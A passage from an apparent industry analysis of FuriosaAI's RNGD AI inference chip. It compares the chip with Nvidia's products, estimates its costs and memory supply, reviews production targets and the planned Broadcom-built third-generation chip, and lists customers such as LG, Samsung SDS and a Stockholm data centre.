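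SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that could test how RNGD compares with Nvidia's chips. It plots each system's total output against the speed each user gets, so a company can't pick a single flattering point. SemiAnalysis already uses it to compare the GB300 NVL72 with the RTX PRO 6000 on Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model. One of its workloads replays real coding-agent sessions, in which the text grows with every turn and the system can reuse most of its earlier work. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, Nvidia has promised verifiable Vera Rubin results and AMD has committed to submitting its next system. RNGD results on InferenceX would be better evidence than anything FuriosaAI has published so far.

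### Nvidia's other advantages

Nvidia's best-known advantage is its software. Programmers have written code for Nvidia GPUs on its CUDA platform since 2007, and most AI tools supported CUDA first. A new model usually runs on Nvidia hardware on the day it comes out. On its home page, FuriosaAI calls RNGD a "drop-in GPU replacement". That is roughly true for applications, but somebody still has to adapt RNGD's software to each new kind of model.

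FuriosaAI argues that its compiler makes this work quicker because it needs less tuning by hand. *Serving gpt-oss-120b at 5.8 ms TPOT with two RNGD cards* (Park, 2025) describes running a new OpenAI model within weeks of its release, which is quick for a small company. Two cards produced a token every 5.8 milliseconds, or about 172 a second. But FuriosaAI still has to do a lot of tuning itself, even if its customers may be spared it. The April improvements for Qwen3-32B took its engineers a month and covered one model and a narrow range of speeds.

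Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also exchange data much faster than RNGD. A B200's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, about 14 times RNGD's 64. FuriosaAI's comparison leaves out this advantage because it uses the RTX PRO 6000, which doesn't have NVLink, as CloudRift's *RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs* points out. But that card has 96 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as RNGD, so four of them could each run a separate copy of Qwen3-32B without exchanging data during the calculation. FuriosaAI doesn't mention in its posts whether it tried this.

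FuriosaAI presents its simpler connections as a benefit. The company's *Introducing Furiosa NXT RNGD Server* stresses that the server uses PCIe, the standard connection for cards inside a computer, and fits existing data centres. For larger systems, the Korean chip company MangoBoost is working with FuriosaAI to link RNGD servers over a 400-gigabit network, which carries up to 50 gigabytes a second.

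Air cooling gives RNGD a major advantage over Nvidia's NVL72 systems, which need liquid cooling and draw more than 100 kilowatts per rack. Few ordinary company data centres could install one without major building work. Air cooling gives RNGD little advantage over the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which is also an air-cooled PCIe card, but more RNGD cards fit within the same power limit.

Nvidia can also supply far more chips. FuriosaAI depends on the same foundry, TSMC, and on memory that is scarce across the industry. Dina reports that the American memory maker Micron expects the shortage to worsen into 2028. Scarcity can also help FuriosaAI if customers can't get Nvidia cards or balk at their price, which rose 21% between June and September.

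RNGD can't match the versatility of Nvidia's GPUs. A company can use the same Nvidia machine to run a model for customers during the day and train one at night, or use it for graphics and scientific work. An RNGD card can only run trained models, so it sits idle when demand is low. Its lower running costs have to make up for that idle time.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia has also moved into specialised inference chips. In December 2025, Groq announced that it had non-exclusively licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff joined Nvidia, while Groq remained a separate company and kept its cloud service.

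Groq's design goes much further than RNGD's in avoiding slow memory. It keeps the weights in memory on the processor and uses no HBM, which makes it very fast for each user. But the first version of the chip had only 230 megabytes of memory, so holding a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight took more than 300 chips, compared with two RNGD cards.

In March 2026, Nvidia presented a rack of 256 Groq-designed chips meant to work alongside Vera Rubin GPUs. It planned to ship the rack in the second half of the year. The GPUs have the large memory that long texts require, and the Groq chips speed up the decode stage.

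Nvidia's deal with Groq supports FuriosaAI's argument that GPUs aren't the best choice for all inference, since Nvidia paid a lot for an alternative. It also makes FuriosaAI's position harder, because a large customer that wants specialised chips can now buy them from Nvidia along with its GPUs and software. Nvidia is aiming the Groq racks at operators that want very fast answers from very large models. Those systems are less of a threat to FuriosaAI in company data centres with 15-kilowatt racks, where its main Nvidia competitor is the RTX PRO 6000.

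## Making 20,000 cards in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027

FuriosaAI expects to produce 20,000 RNGD cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027, according to the announcement that Design & Reuse carried. In January, BusinessWorld's *AI chip startup FuriosaAI plans $500 M round before IPO* (2026) listed RNGD production among the purposes of the Series D.

### From wafer to card

FuriosaAI designs the processor's logic, and at least four other companies help turn the design into a card. Global Unichip Corporation (GUC), a Taiwanese chip-design services company, designed the layout of the circuits on silicon and the package that holds the processor and its memory. It also took on testing and manufacturing logistics, according to FuriosaAI (2024).

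TSMC makes the processors on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. Paik said at Hot Chips that the processor measures 653 square millimetres, which is large for a chip. About 82 fit on a wafer, and some will have defects, which are more likely on larger chips. The spare slice in each of RNGD's processing elements lets FuriosaAI use some defective chips it would otherwise have to throw away.

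The memory comes from SK hynix, which FuriosaAI names as a production partner. Each card needs two 24-gigabyte stacks of HBM3, and each stack contains 12 memory chips. SK hynix makes the chips on its own wafers, runs vertical wires through the chips and bonds them on top of one another.

TSMC then joins the processor and the two stacks using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Each stack has 1,024 data lines to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so all three parts sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with much finer wiring. ASUS mounts the finished package on a card.

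FuriosaAI has not published how long these steps take. The times below are rough norms for the industry.

| Step | Company | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processors | TSMC | 3–4 months |
| Making and stacking the memory | SK hynix | About 6 months, in parallel with the processors |
| Joining processor and memory | TSMC | 1–2 months |
| Assembling and testing the card | ASUS | About 1 month |

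Memory takes the longest to arrive, so FuriosaAI has to order it at least eight months before the card is ready. Design starts even earlier. FuriosaAI began developing RNGD in 2022, received the first sample chips in May 2024 and took its first volume delivery 20 months later.

### What FuriosaAI pays before it sells a card

FuriosaAI doesn't disclose what a card costs to make, but the cost of its memory can be estimated from HBM prices. The market research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Each card has 48 gigabytes, or 384 gigabits, of HBM, which would cost about $640 at the 2026 price and $1,420 at the 2027 price.

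The other figures in this estimate are assumptions: that TSMC charges $18,000 for a wafer, that 50 of the 82 processors on it work, and that packaging, other parts, assembly and testing together cost $1,000 per card.

| Estimated cost | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | $360 | $360 |
| 48 GB of HBM | $640 | $1,420 |
| Packaging, other parts, assembly and testing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One card | $2,000 | $2,780 |
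| All the cards planned for the year | $40 million | $111 million |

On these assumptions, doubling output almost triples the cost, because memory becomes so much more expensive. The real bill could be well above this, because FuriosaAI is a small customer and probably pays more than the average price. But TrendForce's average covers all generations of HBM, and RNGD uses an older one that may be cheaper.

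FuriosaAI doesn't need the whole $111 million upfront, because money from early sales can pay for later batches. If nine months pass between paying for parts and collecting from the customer, about $83 million is tied up at any time.

Even at twice the estimated cost, making 40,000 cards would take $222 million, or 36% of the round, so production alone doesn't explain why FuriosaAI raised $620 million. The company also needs money for its next chip, which will bring in no revenue for years.

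Legal notices from FuriosaAI (2026) set payment dates between 8 July and 30 September for up to 722 billion won ($547 million) of new shares, about 88% of the round. All of these were redeemable convertible preferred shares, the kind that the Export-Import Bank had agreed to buy, so most of the other investors' money seems to have gone into them too.

The first instalment came too late to pay for most of the 2026 cards. Even for cards finished in December, FuriosaAI would have had to order memory around April, before that instalment. It must have relied mainly on earlier funds, including the $125 million from its 2025 bridge round. Evertiq's *FuriosaAI closes $125M round to scale production of AI inference chip* (2025) listed faster mass production as one purpose of that money, and the first batch arrived about six months after the round closed. The Series D instalments fit the 2027 plan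 better, because FuriosaAI would have had to order memory for cards due in the first half of 2027 between about May and October 2026.

### The record so far

FuriosaAI has kept the same target for 2026 since January. Its plan for 2027 first became public in July, when *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전* (이, 2026) reported it, citing industry sources.

| Date in 2026 | Reported output or plan | Source |
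|---|---|---|
| 28 January | First 4,000 chips received; 20,000 planned for 2026 | Digital Today |
| 28 February | About 1,000 a month; 2,000–3,000 a month planned by year-end | KoreaTechDesk |
| 13 July | 40,000–50,000 planned for 2027 | 이 |
| August | More than 100,000 planned for 2026 and 2027 together | IFA Berlin |
| 29 October | 20,000 expected in 2026; more than 40,000 planned for 2027 | Design & Reuse |

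The August figure, from FuriosaAI's exhibitor page for the trade fair, doesn't fit the others. Output of 20,000 cards in 2026 and 50,000 in 2027 would total 70,000, so FuriosaAI would need at least another 30,000 to reach 100,000. The company has not explained the difference. The October announcement is the better guide because it is newer and more specific.

Whether the monthly rates add up to 20,000 depends on how early production increased and whether the first 4,000 count separately. FuriosaAI said it had already received those units from TSMC and ASUS and that they were available to customers. But Digital Today reported that FuriosaAI had received 4,000 chips and was starting to ship them as cards. If so, the 1,000 a month reported in February may have been cards ASUS was making from that first batch of chips.

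| How the monthly rate changes | Total for 2026 if the first 4,000 are extra | Total if the monthly rate includes them |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 2,000 in December | 20,500 | 18,000 |
| Rises steadily to 3,000 in December | 26,000 | 24,000 |
| Stays at 1,000 until September, then 2,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Stays at 1,000 until September, then 3,000 | 21,000 | 18,000 |

The target is therefore reachable, but FuriosaAI could miss it by several thousand cards if the increase came late. A rate of 3,000 a month would produce 36,000 cards in 2027. To make 40,000, FuriosaAI needs to average about 3,300 a month, and 50,000 would take almost 4,200.

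FuriosaAI has not published how many cards it has shipped. On 29 October, Dina cited Bloomberg reporting that TSMC was making 20,000 chips during the year, and FuriosaAI still called 20,000 an expectation. Neither figure measures deliveries to customers. A processor that leaves TSMC's wafer line in December will not be part of a finished card until early 2027, so TSMC could make 20,000 chips in 2026 while FuriosaAI finishes fewer than 20,000 cards that year.

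### Why memory is scarce

HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity, according to TrendForce's forecast. A memory maker that produces more HBM therefore has to give up much more memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. TrendForce expects ordinary memory prices to hold or rise throughout 2027, so memory makers have little reason to make less of it for a small HBM customer.

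New factory equipment will help, but slowly. TrendForce expects Samsung and SK hynix to raise their combined capacity for wiring HBM stacks 42% by the end of 2027, from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month. Capacity for CoWoS-type packaging should grow 83% over the same period, from 150,000 to 275,000. If both forecasts are right, memory supply will limit AI chip production more than packaging will.

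Memory supply, rather than processor manufacturing, already limits how fast Nvidia can ship its largest systems, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race*. The article forecasts that HBM will stay scarce until at least 2028.

Nvidia also buys memory from SK hynix, according to Edaily, so FuriosaAI has to compete with Nvidia for supply. TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42% of HBM demand in 2027 and Google for 31%. All other buyers, including AMD, Amazon and FuriosaAI, would make up the remaining 27%.

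### What FuriosaAI has secured for 2027

FuriosaAI told reporters that it had secured the memory and factory capacity to make more than 40,000 cards in 2027. Agreements to secure supply range from prepaid contracts, under which the supplier must deliver a fixed quantity at a fixed price, to customer forecasts, for which the supplier reserves capacity that it can later reduce. FuriosaAI has not disclosed which kind of agreement it has, whether the price is fixed or how much it has paid.

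The price of memory matters almost as much as the quantity. If FuriosaAI locked in the 2026 average price, the memory for 40,000 cards would cost $26 million. At the 2027 average price, it would cost $57 million. If a contract guaranteed the quantity but followed the market price, FuriosaAI would have to cover the extra $31 million itself or charge its customers more.

People elsewhere in the industry doubt that a startup can get enough HBM. *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?* (전, 2026) quotes an unnamed source at another AI chip business, who said that even large companies were struggling to find any. The source was talking about FuriosaAI's next chip, which needs far more memory than RNGD. A FuriosaAI representative answered that the supply problem would solve itself if the company brought the chip to market successfully. The company's statement about RNGD in 2027 is much firmer,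 and plausible because the quantities are small.

### How small 40,000 cards is

At 48 gigabytes each, 40,000 cards need 1.92 million gigabytes of HBM, or 80,000 stacks containing 960,000 memory chips. Assuming SK hynix gets 400 usable chips from each wafer, it would need 2,400 wafers. TrendForce puts SK hynix's current HBM capacity at 200,000 wafers a month, so SK hynix would need about nine hours of production at that rate to supply FuriosaAI's memory for 2027.

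Packaging takes even less of the available capacity. A wafer holds about 50 RNGD packages, so 40,000 cards need about 800 wafers, roughly four hours of output at the current capacity of 150,000 wafers a month.

Suppliers could easily fill an order of this size, but they would lose almost nothing by turning it down, so FuriosaAI has little bargaining power. SK hynix may have other reasons to help, since a successful Korean chip company would be a useful customer in the long run and the government wants FuriosaAI to succeed. Neither SK hynix nor the government has announced any special treatment.

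Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it makes, so memory is a better basis for comparison. If Samsung and SK hynix expand evenly over 2027, they will be able to process about 5.5 million HBM wafers that year. FuriosaAI's 2,400 wafers would be about 0.04% of that, while Nvidia is expected to account for 42% of demand. Nvidia will therefore use roughly a thousand times as much HBM as FuriosaAI. This estimate is rough and leaves out Micron, the third manufacturer.

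The gap in money is similar. By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, more than 600 times FuriosaAI's Series D. That was $111 billion more than three months earlier, an increase Nvidia attributed mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

The Chinese technology company Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C AI chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That is 30 times FuriosaAI's target for RNGD cards that year.

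At 180 watts each, 40,000 RNGD cards would draw 7.2 megawatts. They would fill 5,000 of FuriosaAI's own servers, which would draw 15 megawatts in total. That is enough power for at most 150 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. The largest AI data centres now under construction will each draw a gigawatt or more, so FuriosaAI's whole output for 2027 would use less than 2% of the power of one of them.

### What could go wrong

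Memory is the most likely cause of a shortfall. If SK hynix delivered a quarter less memory than planned in 2027, FuriosaAI could make only 30,000 cards instead of 40,000, however many processors it had. Switching to another supplier would take months of testing. The new money lets FuriosaAI pay in advance, which makes it a more attractive customer, but it can't outbid Nvidia.

RNGD also uses an older generation of memory, HBM3, which may become harder to find as manufacturers move their production lines to newer products. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to make up 51% of HBM shipments in 2027, up from 31% in 2026. FuriosaAI can avoid this problem by switching to HBM3E, a faster version of HBM3 that came out before HBM4. KoreaTechDesk reported in February that the company planned a card called Renegade+ with about 72 gigabytes of HBM3E, and a Renegade+ Max with two processors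 and 144 gigabytes. It planned to start producing the Max in the second half of 2026.

The Renegade+ and Max versions would need more memory, the scarcest part, than the ordinary RNGD card. If all 40,000 cards were Renegade+, they would use 2.88 million gigabytes, 50% more than the same number of ordinary cards. If they were all Max, they would use three times as much memory as the ordinary cards and need 80,000 processors. FuriosaAI has not said which versions its 2027 target covers.

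Packaging is a smaller risk because its capacity is growing faster. But GUC designed RNGD's package for TSMC's process, so FuriosaAI couldn't quickly move the work elsewhere if TSMC gave its lines to larger customers. Cash helps mainly if FuriosaAI uses it to reserve a place before the lines are full.

Poor yield, meaning too few working chips per wafer, would be cheap to fix if FuriosaAI noticed it in time. If only 40 processors per wafer worked instead of 50, the company would need 1,000 wafers instead of 800. The extra wafers would cost $3.6 million and take three or four months to make. Packaging failures would do more harm, because a faulty package usually ruins two good memory stacks along with the processor. If 5% of packages failed, FuriosaAI would need about 4,200 extra stacks to finish 40,000 cards. The extra parts would cost less than $4 million, but the memory might not be available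 at any price.

FuriosaAI could also make the cards and fail to sell them. Ten thousand unsold cards would tie up about $28 million, based on the cost estimate above, and would lose value as newer chips came out. KoreaTechDesk warned that the company might have to cut prices to win its first big customers. Large orders add uncertainty. A single Swedish project for 8,800 cards equals 44% of the planned output for 2026, so a delay there would leave FuriosaAI with a lot of stock.

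The Series D gives FuriosaAI enough cash to hold unsold cards for a while instead of selling them at a discount. The company can also order processors in stages and stop if demand weakens, because TSMC needs only a few months' notice. It has less flexibility with memory purchases, which it must commit to earlier. It might be able to resell spare HBM3 while the shortage lasts, if its contract allows that, but fewer and fewer new chips use HBM3.

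## The third-generation chip with Broadcom

FuriosaAI plans to make its next chip, Gen 3, on a 2-nanometre process and use HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, instead of HBM3. Financial News reports that the chip is codenamed Stork. Cho Young-jin, a FuriosaAI vice-president, presented the design at a chip-design conference in September 2026. 전 reported the figures, which are still targets.

| | RNGD | Gen 3 (planned) | Increase |
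|---|---|---|---|
| Process | TSMC, 5 nm | TSMC, 2 nm | |
| HBM stacks | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Memory | 48 GB | 576 GB | 12 times |
| Memory speed | 1.5 TB a second | 48 TB a second | 32 times |
| Peak arithmetic | 1 petaflop | 32 petaflops | 32 times |
| Main processor silicon | One piece of 653 mm² | Two pieces of nearly 850 mm² | 2.6 times |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. RNGD reaches one petaflop only with 4-bit numbers, so the 32 petaflops are probably for 4-bit numbers too.

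The machines that print chips can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once, so FuriosaAI can't make a single piece of silicon larger than that. It plans to put two large pieces side by side, with separate, smaller pieces for input and output. Cho said Gen 3 would be about eight times the physical size of RNGD. That presumably refers to the whole package, including the memory.

RNGD takes 32 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, and Gen 3 would take 12. Even with its memory full of weights and conversations, Gen 3 could therefore generate up to 83 tokens a second for each user, compared with 31 on RNGD.

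FuriosaAI has not announced how much power Gen 3 will draw. Even if it did four times as much work per watt as RNGD, it would need about 1,440 watts to deliver 32 times the performance. At that power it would probably need liquid cooling, so it would not suit many of the air-cooled company data centres where RNGD fits easily.

### Why large cloud companies need linked chips

FuriosaAI is aiming Gen 3 at hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Some of the models they serve have a trillion parameters or more. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. Two Gen 3 chips could hold that much, but it would take 21 RNGD cards across three servers.

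Many of these models are mixtures of experts, like LG's K-EXAONE. If a model has 256 experts, or groups of weights, in each layer and uses eight of them per token, a batch of 32 tokens gives each expert one token on average, so the chips fetch most weights for a single use. For each expert to handle 32 tokens, the batch must grow to 1,024, and only a large group of chips has enough memory for that many conversations.

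Operators therefore put different experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. In every layer, any chip may have to send data to any other. In its May announcement of the Broadcom partnership, FuriosaAI (2026) said it was designing Gen 3's connections for this all-to-all traffic.

RNGD's connections are too slow for it. Suppose each token is a list of 7,000 one-byte numbers, the model has 60 layers and each card serves 32 users. Each card then has to send about 215 megabytes to produce one token for every user.

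| Connection | Time to send the data |
|---|---|
| RNGD cards within one server, 64 GB a second each | 3.4 milliseconds |
| Eight RNGD cards sharing a 50 GB-a-second network link | 34 milliseconds |
| Nvidia B200 GPUs, 900 GB a second each | 0.24 milliseconds |

With the shared network link, no user could get more than about 29 tokens a second, however fast the chips were.

Gen 3 will link chips directly using Broadcom's version of Ethernet, the standard computer networking technology. 이 describes this as an attempt to get past the barrier of Nvidia's proprietary NVLink. The Register expects Gen 3 to use large switches such as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Partners With FuriosaAI on 2nm AI Chip Reportedly Made by TSMC* (2026). One Tomahawk 6 carries 102.4 terabits a second, enough to give 64 chips 200 gigabytes a second each. Matching the speed of the B200's links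 would take five of these switches in parallel. FuriosaAI has not said how fast Gen 3's links will be or how many chips a rack will hold.

### Who does what

FuriosaAI supplies the software and the processor architecture, which it is adapting from RNGD's. Broadcom contributes the Ethernet and PCIe circuits, the packaging and the network switches. TSMC will manufacture the processors.

Broadcom is selling FuriosaAI a turnkey service, in which one contractor takes a chip from design to finished package. Global Unichip did much of this work for RNGD. Broadcom has more experience with very large packages, and its 3.5D packaging platform holds up to 12 HBM stacks and more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, according to TechPowerUp. FuriosaAI has not confirmed that it chose this platform, but Gen 3 would use all 12 HBM positions if it did.

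The companies have not published the value of their contract. TrendForce cites an industry estimate "in the KRW 200 billion range", which in Korean usage means anything from 200 billion to just under 300 billion won ($152 million to $227 million). Financial News put the value above 200 billion won and described the contract as cooperation on mass production. The amount is too small to cover large-scale production, because memory alone for 10,000 chips could use up most of it.

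Broadcom may be working with FuriosaAI for commercial reasons, so the deal is not necessarily an endorsement of the startup's technology. According to industry sources cited by TrendForce, Broadcom lost some big customers because it kept charging prices meant for companies such as Google, even though its service was technically little better than its competitors'. The sources say Broadcom then turned to chip startups to replace those customers. Rebellions and another Korean chip startup, DeepX, are reportedly considering similar deals.

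### What Gen 3 could cost

The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing a complex 2-nanometre chip costs about $725 million, including software and testing, which is more than the whole Series D. But its estimates for 5-nanometre designs exceed $400 million, and FuriosaAI had raised only $246 million in total by July 2025, after designing both Warboy and RNGD. If Gen 3 is cheaper than the estimate by a similar proportion, it would cost roughly $300 million to $400 million, or between half and two-thirds of the round. The Broadcom contract would probably account for part of that. The saving could be smaller, however, because Gen 3 is a much harder design than RNGD.

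FuriosaAI's own plans point to a higher figure. In July, the company was reportedly drawing up a medium- to long-term research and development plan worth trillions of won, with much of the money going to Gen 3. Even one trillion won ($758 million) is more than the 820 billion won it raised, although the plan may run well beyond 2028.

The Series D must also fund RNGD production and software, and FuriosaAI has not said how it will divide the money. If RNGD production ties up $83 million, as estimated above for 2027, and Gen 3 costs $300 million to $400 million, between $137 million and $237 million remains for everything else. That might be enough to reach the first samples.

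Volume production would need more money. At TrendForce's forecast HBM price for 2027, the 576 gigabytes in each Gen 3 chip would cost about $17,000, compared with $1,420 for the memory on an RNGD card. Memory for 10,000 chips would cost about $170 million, not including processors or packaging. The stock market listing expected in 2027 or 2028 could raise the money, but FuriosaAI would then have to persuade investors to buy shares before it had sold any Gen 3 chips.

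### Where the HBM4E will come from

Ten thousand Gen 3 chips would need 120,000 memory stacks, 50% more than the 40,000 RNGD cards planned for 2027 would need. FuriosaAI has publicly responded to doubts about supply by saying that a successful launch would solve the problem, but this is circular because the company can't launch the chip without the memory.

A better explanation comes from people in the industry, who told 전 that FuriosaAI probably accepted Broadcom's high price partly because Broadcom has already secured large amounts of HBM and advanced factory capacity. A small company might get its memory as part of Broadcom's much larger orders.

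*삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum in July on more than $200 billion of cooperation by 2030. Samsung is to supply HBM for Broadcom's next AI chips. It will also manufacture some Broadcom chips on its 2-nanometre process, although FuriosaAI plans to use TSMC. According to *브로드컴 AI 매출 1160억달러 전망…삼성전자 HBM·파운드리 '기회'* (박, 2026), JPMorgan expects memory to make up 90% to 95% of what Broadcom buys from Samsung over five years. That is at least $36 billion of memory a year, and the memory for 10,000 Gen 3 chips would be less than 0.5% of it.

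The memorandum is not a firm order, however, and it doesn't mention FuriosaAI. Citi expects Broadcom's AI revenue to reach $116 billion in its 2027 financial year, including $90.3 billion from Google and companies that develop language models. If memory runs short, Broadcom has a strong incentive to supply those customers first. FuriosaAI has not said whether its contract guarantees it any memory.

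Competition between memory makers may help a little. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had all passed Nvidia's tests for HBM4 and were mass-producing it (권, 2026, *젠슨 황 “메모리 3사 HBM4 퀄 통과…양산 진행 중*). But he also said they were competing fiercely to supply Nvidia, and Gen 3's targets depend on the newer HBM4E. Each stack has to hold 48 gigabytes and deliver 4 terabytes a second, the same as the SK hynix HBM4E described in *FuriosaAI Ditches GPU Playbook For 2nm Broadcom-Built Inference Chip* (Mujtaba).

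FuriosaAI could fall back on ordinary HBM4, which it still listed as an option in May. With 36-gigabyte stacks, the chip would have 432 gigabytes. *Korean AI Startup, Furiosa AI, Is Doubling Its Chip Production* (Mujtaba, 2026) had estimated the same total from FuriosaAI's picture of the design. At the basic speed of the HBM4 standard, 2 terabytes a second per stack, Gen 3 would have half its planned memory speed and would generate text about half as fast for a small group of users.

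### Samples in 2028

FuriosaAI expects the first Gen 3 samples in the first half of 2028, according to an Asia Business Daily report relayed by TrendForce, and 전 gives 2028 as the target for commercial launch. RNGD's first volume delivery came 20 months after its first samples. On the same timetable, Gen 3 would reach volume production between September 2029 and February 2030.

Broadcom might shorten Gen 3's development. It and OpenAI developed the Jalapeño inference chip in nine months, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). But a serious error in Gen 3's first samples would delay the chip by several months and probably cost FuriosaAI tens of millions of dollars, because TSMC would have to make new masks (the patterns used to print the chip) and process new wafers.

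Nvidia's 2026 GPU, Rubin, already has 288 gigabytes of memory, a memory speed of 22 terabytes a second and 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference. Gen 3 would have twice the memory and slightly more than twice the memory speed, but only about two-thirds of the arithmetic. It would therefore be a strong chip for decode if it were available today. By the time customers can buy it, Nvidia plans to be selling newer products:

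| Nvidia product | Expected | What Nvidia has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra in the Kyber rack | Planned for 2027, reportedly delayed to 2028 | 144 GPUs in one rack |
| Feynman GPU | 2028 | Stacked processor silicon, custom HBM and TSMC's 1.6 nm process |
| Rosa | 2028 | A general-purpose processor to work with Feynman |
| LP40 | 2028 | An inference chip developed with the former Groq team |
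| NVL1152 | 2028 | A Kyber system eight times the size of the 144-GPU version |

The Feynman, Rosa, LP40 and NVL1152 details come from Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip industry. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* explains that Nvidia will stack pieces of processor silicon instead of placing them side by side. This shortens the distance data travels and so saves power, which is the main advantage FuriosaAI claims for its own chips. Nvidia's manufacturing process will also be a step ahead of Gen 3's.

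Nvidia's plans can slip too. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, Nvidia's rack for Rubin Ultra, was more than 12 months late (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). It blamed a circuit board inside the rack, and customers reportedly rejected Nvidia's stopgap (James, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). Nvidia had also reportedly cut Rubin Ultra from four pieces of processor silicon to two because of manufacturing worries (Shilov, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026). Nvidia responded that its roadmap was intact but did not address the Kyber delay (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026).

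A year's delay at Nvidia would help FuriosaAI only if Gen 3 arrived on time. Nvidia can keep selling its existing racks while it fixes a new one, but FuriosaAI has no other product for hyperscalers. Some hyperscalers may not need an outside supplier by the time Gen 3 arrives. Google and Meta already design their own AI chips with Broadcom too, so FuriosaAI will have to offer them something better than they can get from Broadcom directly.

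## Who buys the chips and what FuriosaAI earns

Until Gen 3 is ready, FuriosaAI has to earn nearly all its revenue from RNGD. Three Korean companies already use the card in live services. The other companies in the table below plan to install it, offer it for trials or help sell it.

| Company | Relationship | Date | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG Group | Live use with its EXAONE models | In commercial use by September 2026 | Undisclosed |
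| Samsung SDS | Live cloud rental | Launched by 5 August 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Upstage | Live use for search summaries on Daum | In use by October 2026 | Undisclosed |
| I/ONX and Velox | Planned data centre in Stockholm | First phase due in early 2027 | 1,800, then more than 7,000 |
| Equinix | Trial site in Lisbon | July 2026 | Undisclosed |
| SysOne | Distribution to Korean public bodies | February 2026 | Undisclosed |
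| Acryl | Cooperation agreement | August 2026 | Undisclosed |
| ASUS | Card manufacturer and infrastructure partner | September 2026 | Undisclosed |

None of these companies has announced a binding order for a stated number of cards. The Stockholm project comes closest, but its figures are plans.

### The three live customers

LG took more than a year to go from a successful test of RNGD to commercial use. FuriosaAI announced the test result in July 2025. A year later, 이 reported that LG had finished validating RNGD with EXAONE but had not yet put it into live service. By 11 September 2026, LG AI Research was using the card commercially, according to 권 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*. FuriosaAI caused part of the delay because it had no mass-produced cards until January 2026. Even so, about eight months passed between the first volume delivery and the report of commercial use.

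FuriosaAI said in the October announcement, carried by Design & Reuse, that LG Group was running "its EXAONE deployments on RNGD". That could mean all of them or only some, and LG could be using a few dozen cards or several thousand.

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, rents FuriosaAI's RNGD cards to its cloud customers. It installed the cards in its data centre at Dongtan, south of Seoul, and offers them in groups of one, two, four or eight, according to ServerNews' *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD* (2026). The data centre uses natural air cooling, which suits RNGD because FuriosaAI designed it for air-cooled buildings. The data centre needs only 12% more power than its computers draw.

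Renting helps FuriosaAI reach companies that would hesitate to buy an unfamiliar chip, because they can try one card for a short time and stop if their model runs badly. But a new customer doesn't necessarily mean a new sale, since Samsung SDS can rent the same card to one company after another. Neither Samsung SDS nor FuriosaAI has published the terms of their arrangement. If Samsung SDS bought the cards, FuriosaAI has already been paid and Samsung SDS bears the loss when they sit idle. If the companies share the rent, FuriosaAI earns money only when customers use the cards.

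Upstage runs its Solar language model on RNGD cards to write search summaries for Daum, a Korean web portal. AXZ operates Daum in partnership with Upstage and plans to extend the summaries to shopping and restaurant recommendations, according to FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD powers AI-generated overviews for millions of users on Daum*. FuriosaAI says the cards match the performance of Nvidia's H200 in this service while using less power.

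A service with millions of users doesn't necessarily need many cards. If Daum produced five million summaries a day, each 300 tokens long, it would generate an average of about 17,400 tokens a second. In FuriosaAI's March test of a 32-billion-parameter model, four cards produced about 1,100 tokens a second, so Daum would need about 63 cards at that rate. Handling three times the average load at busy hours would take about 190, or 1% of the 20,000 cards planned for 2026. The actual number depends on the size of Solar, how much text the model reads before it answers, and how often Daum can reuse an earlier summary. On this estimate, FuriosaAI needs many more customers like Daum to sell all 20,000 cards.

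FuriosaAI did not name LG or Samsung SDS among its Series D investors, so their decisions to use its chip are better evidence of the chip's quality than praise from shareholders. Upstage is a little less independent, because the National Growth Fund has invested in both Upstage and FuriosaAI and wants Korean models to run on Korean chips.

### The Stockholm data centre

The largest known customer is a project in Stockholm, where Velox is building a 15-megawatt data centre and the American company I/ONX HPC will install the computers. According to FuriosaAI (2026), I/ONX plans to deploy 1,800 RNGD cards in the first phase and more than 7,000 in later phases.

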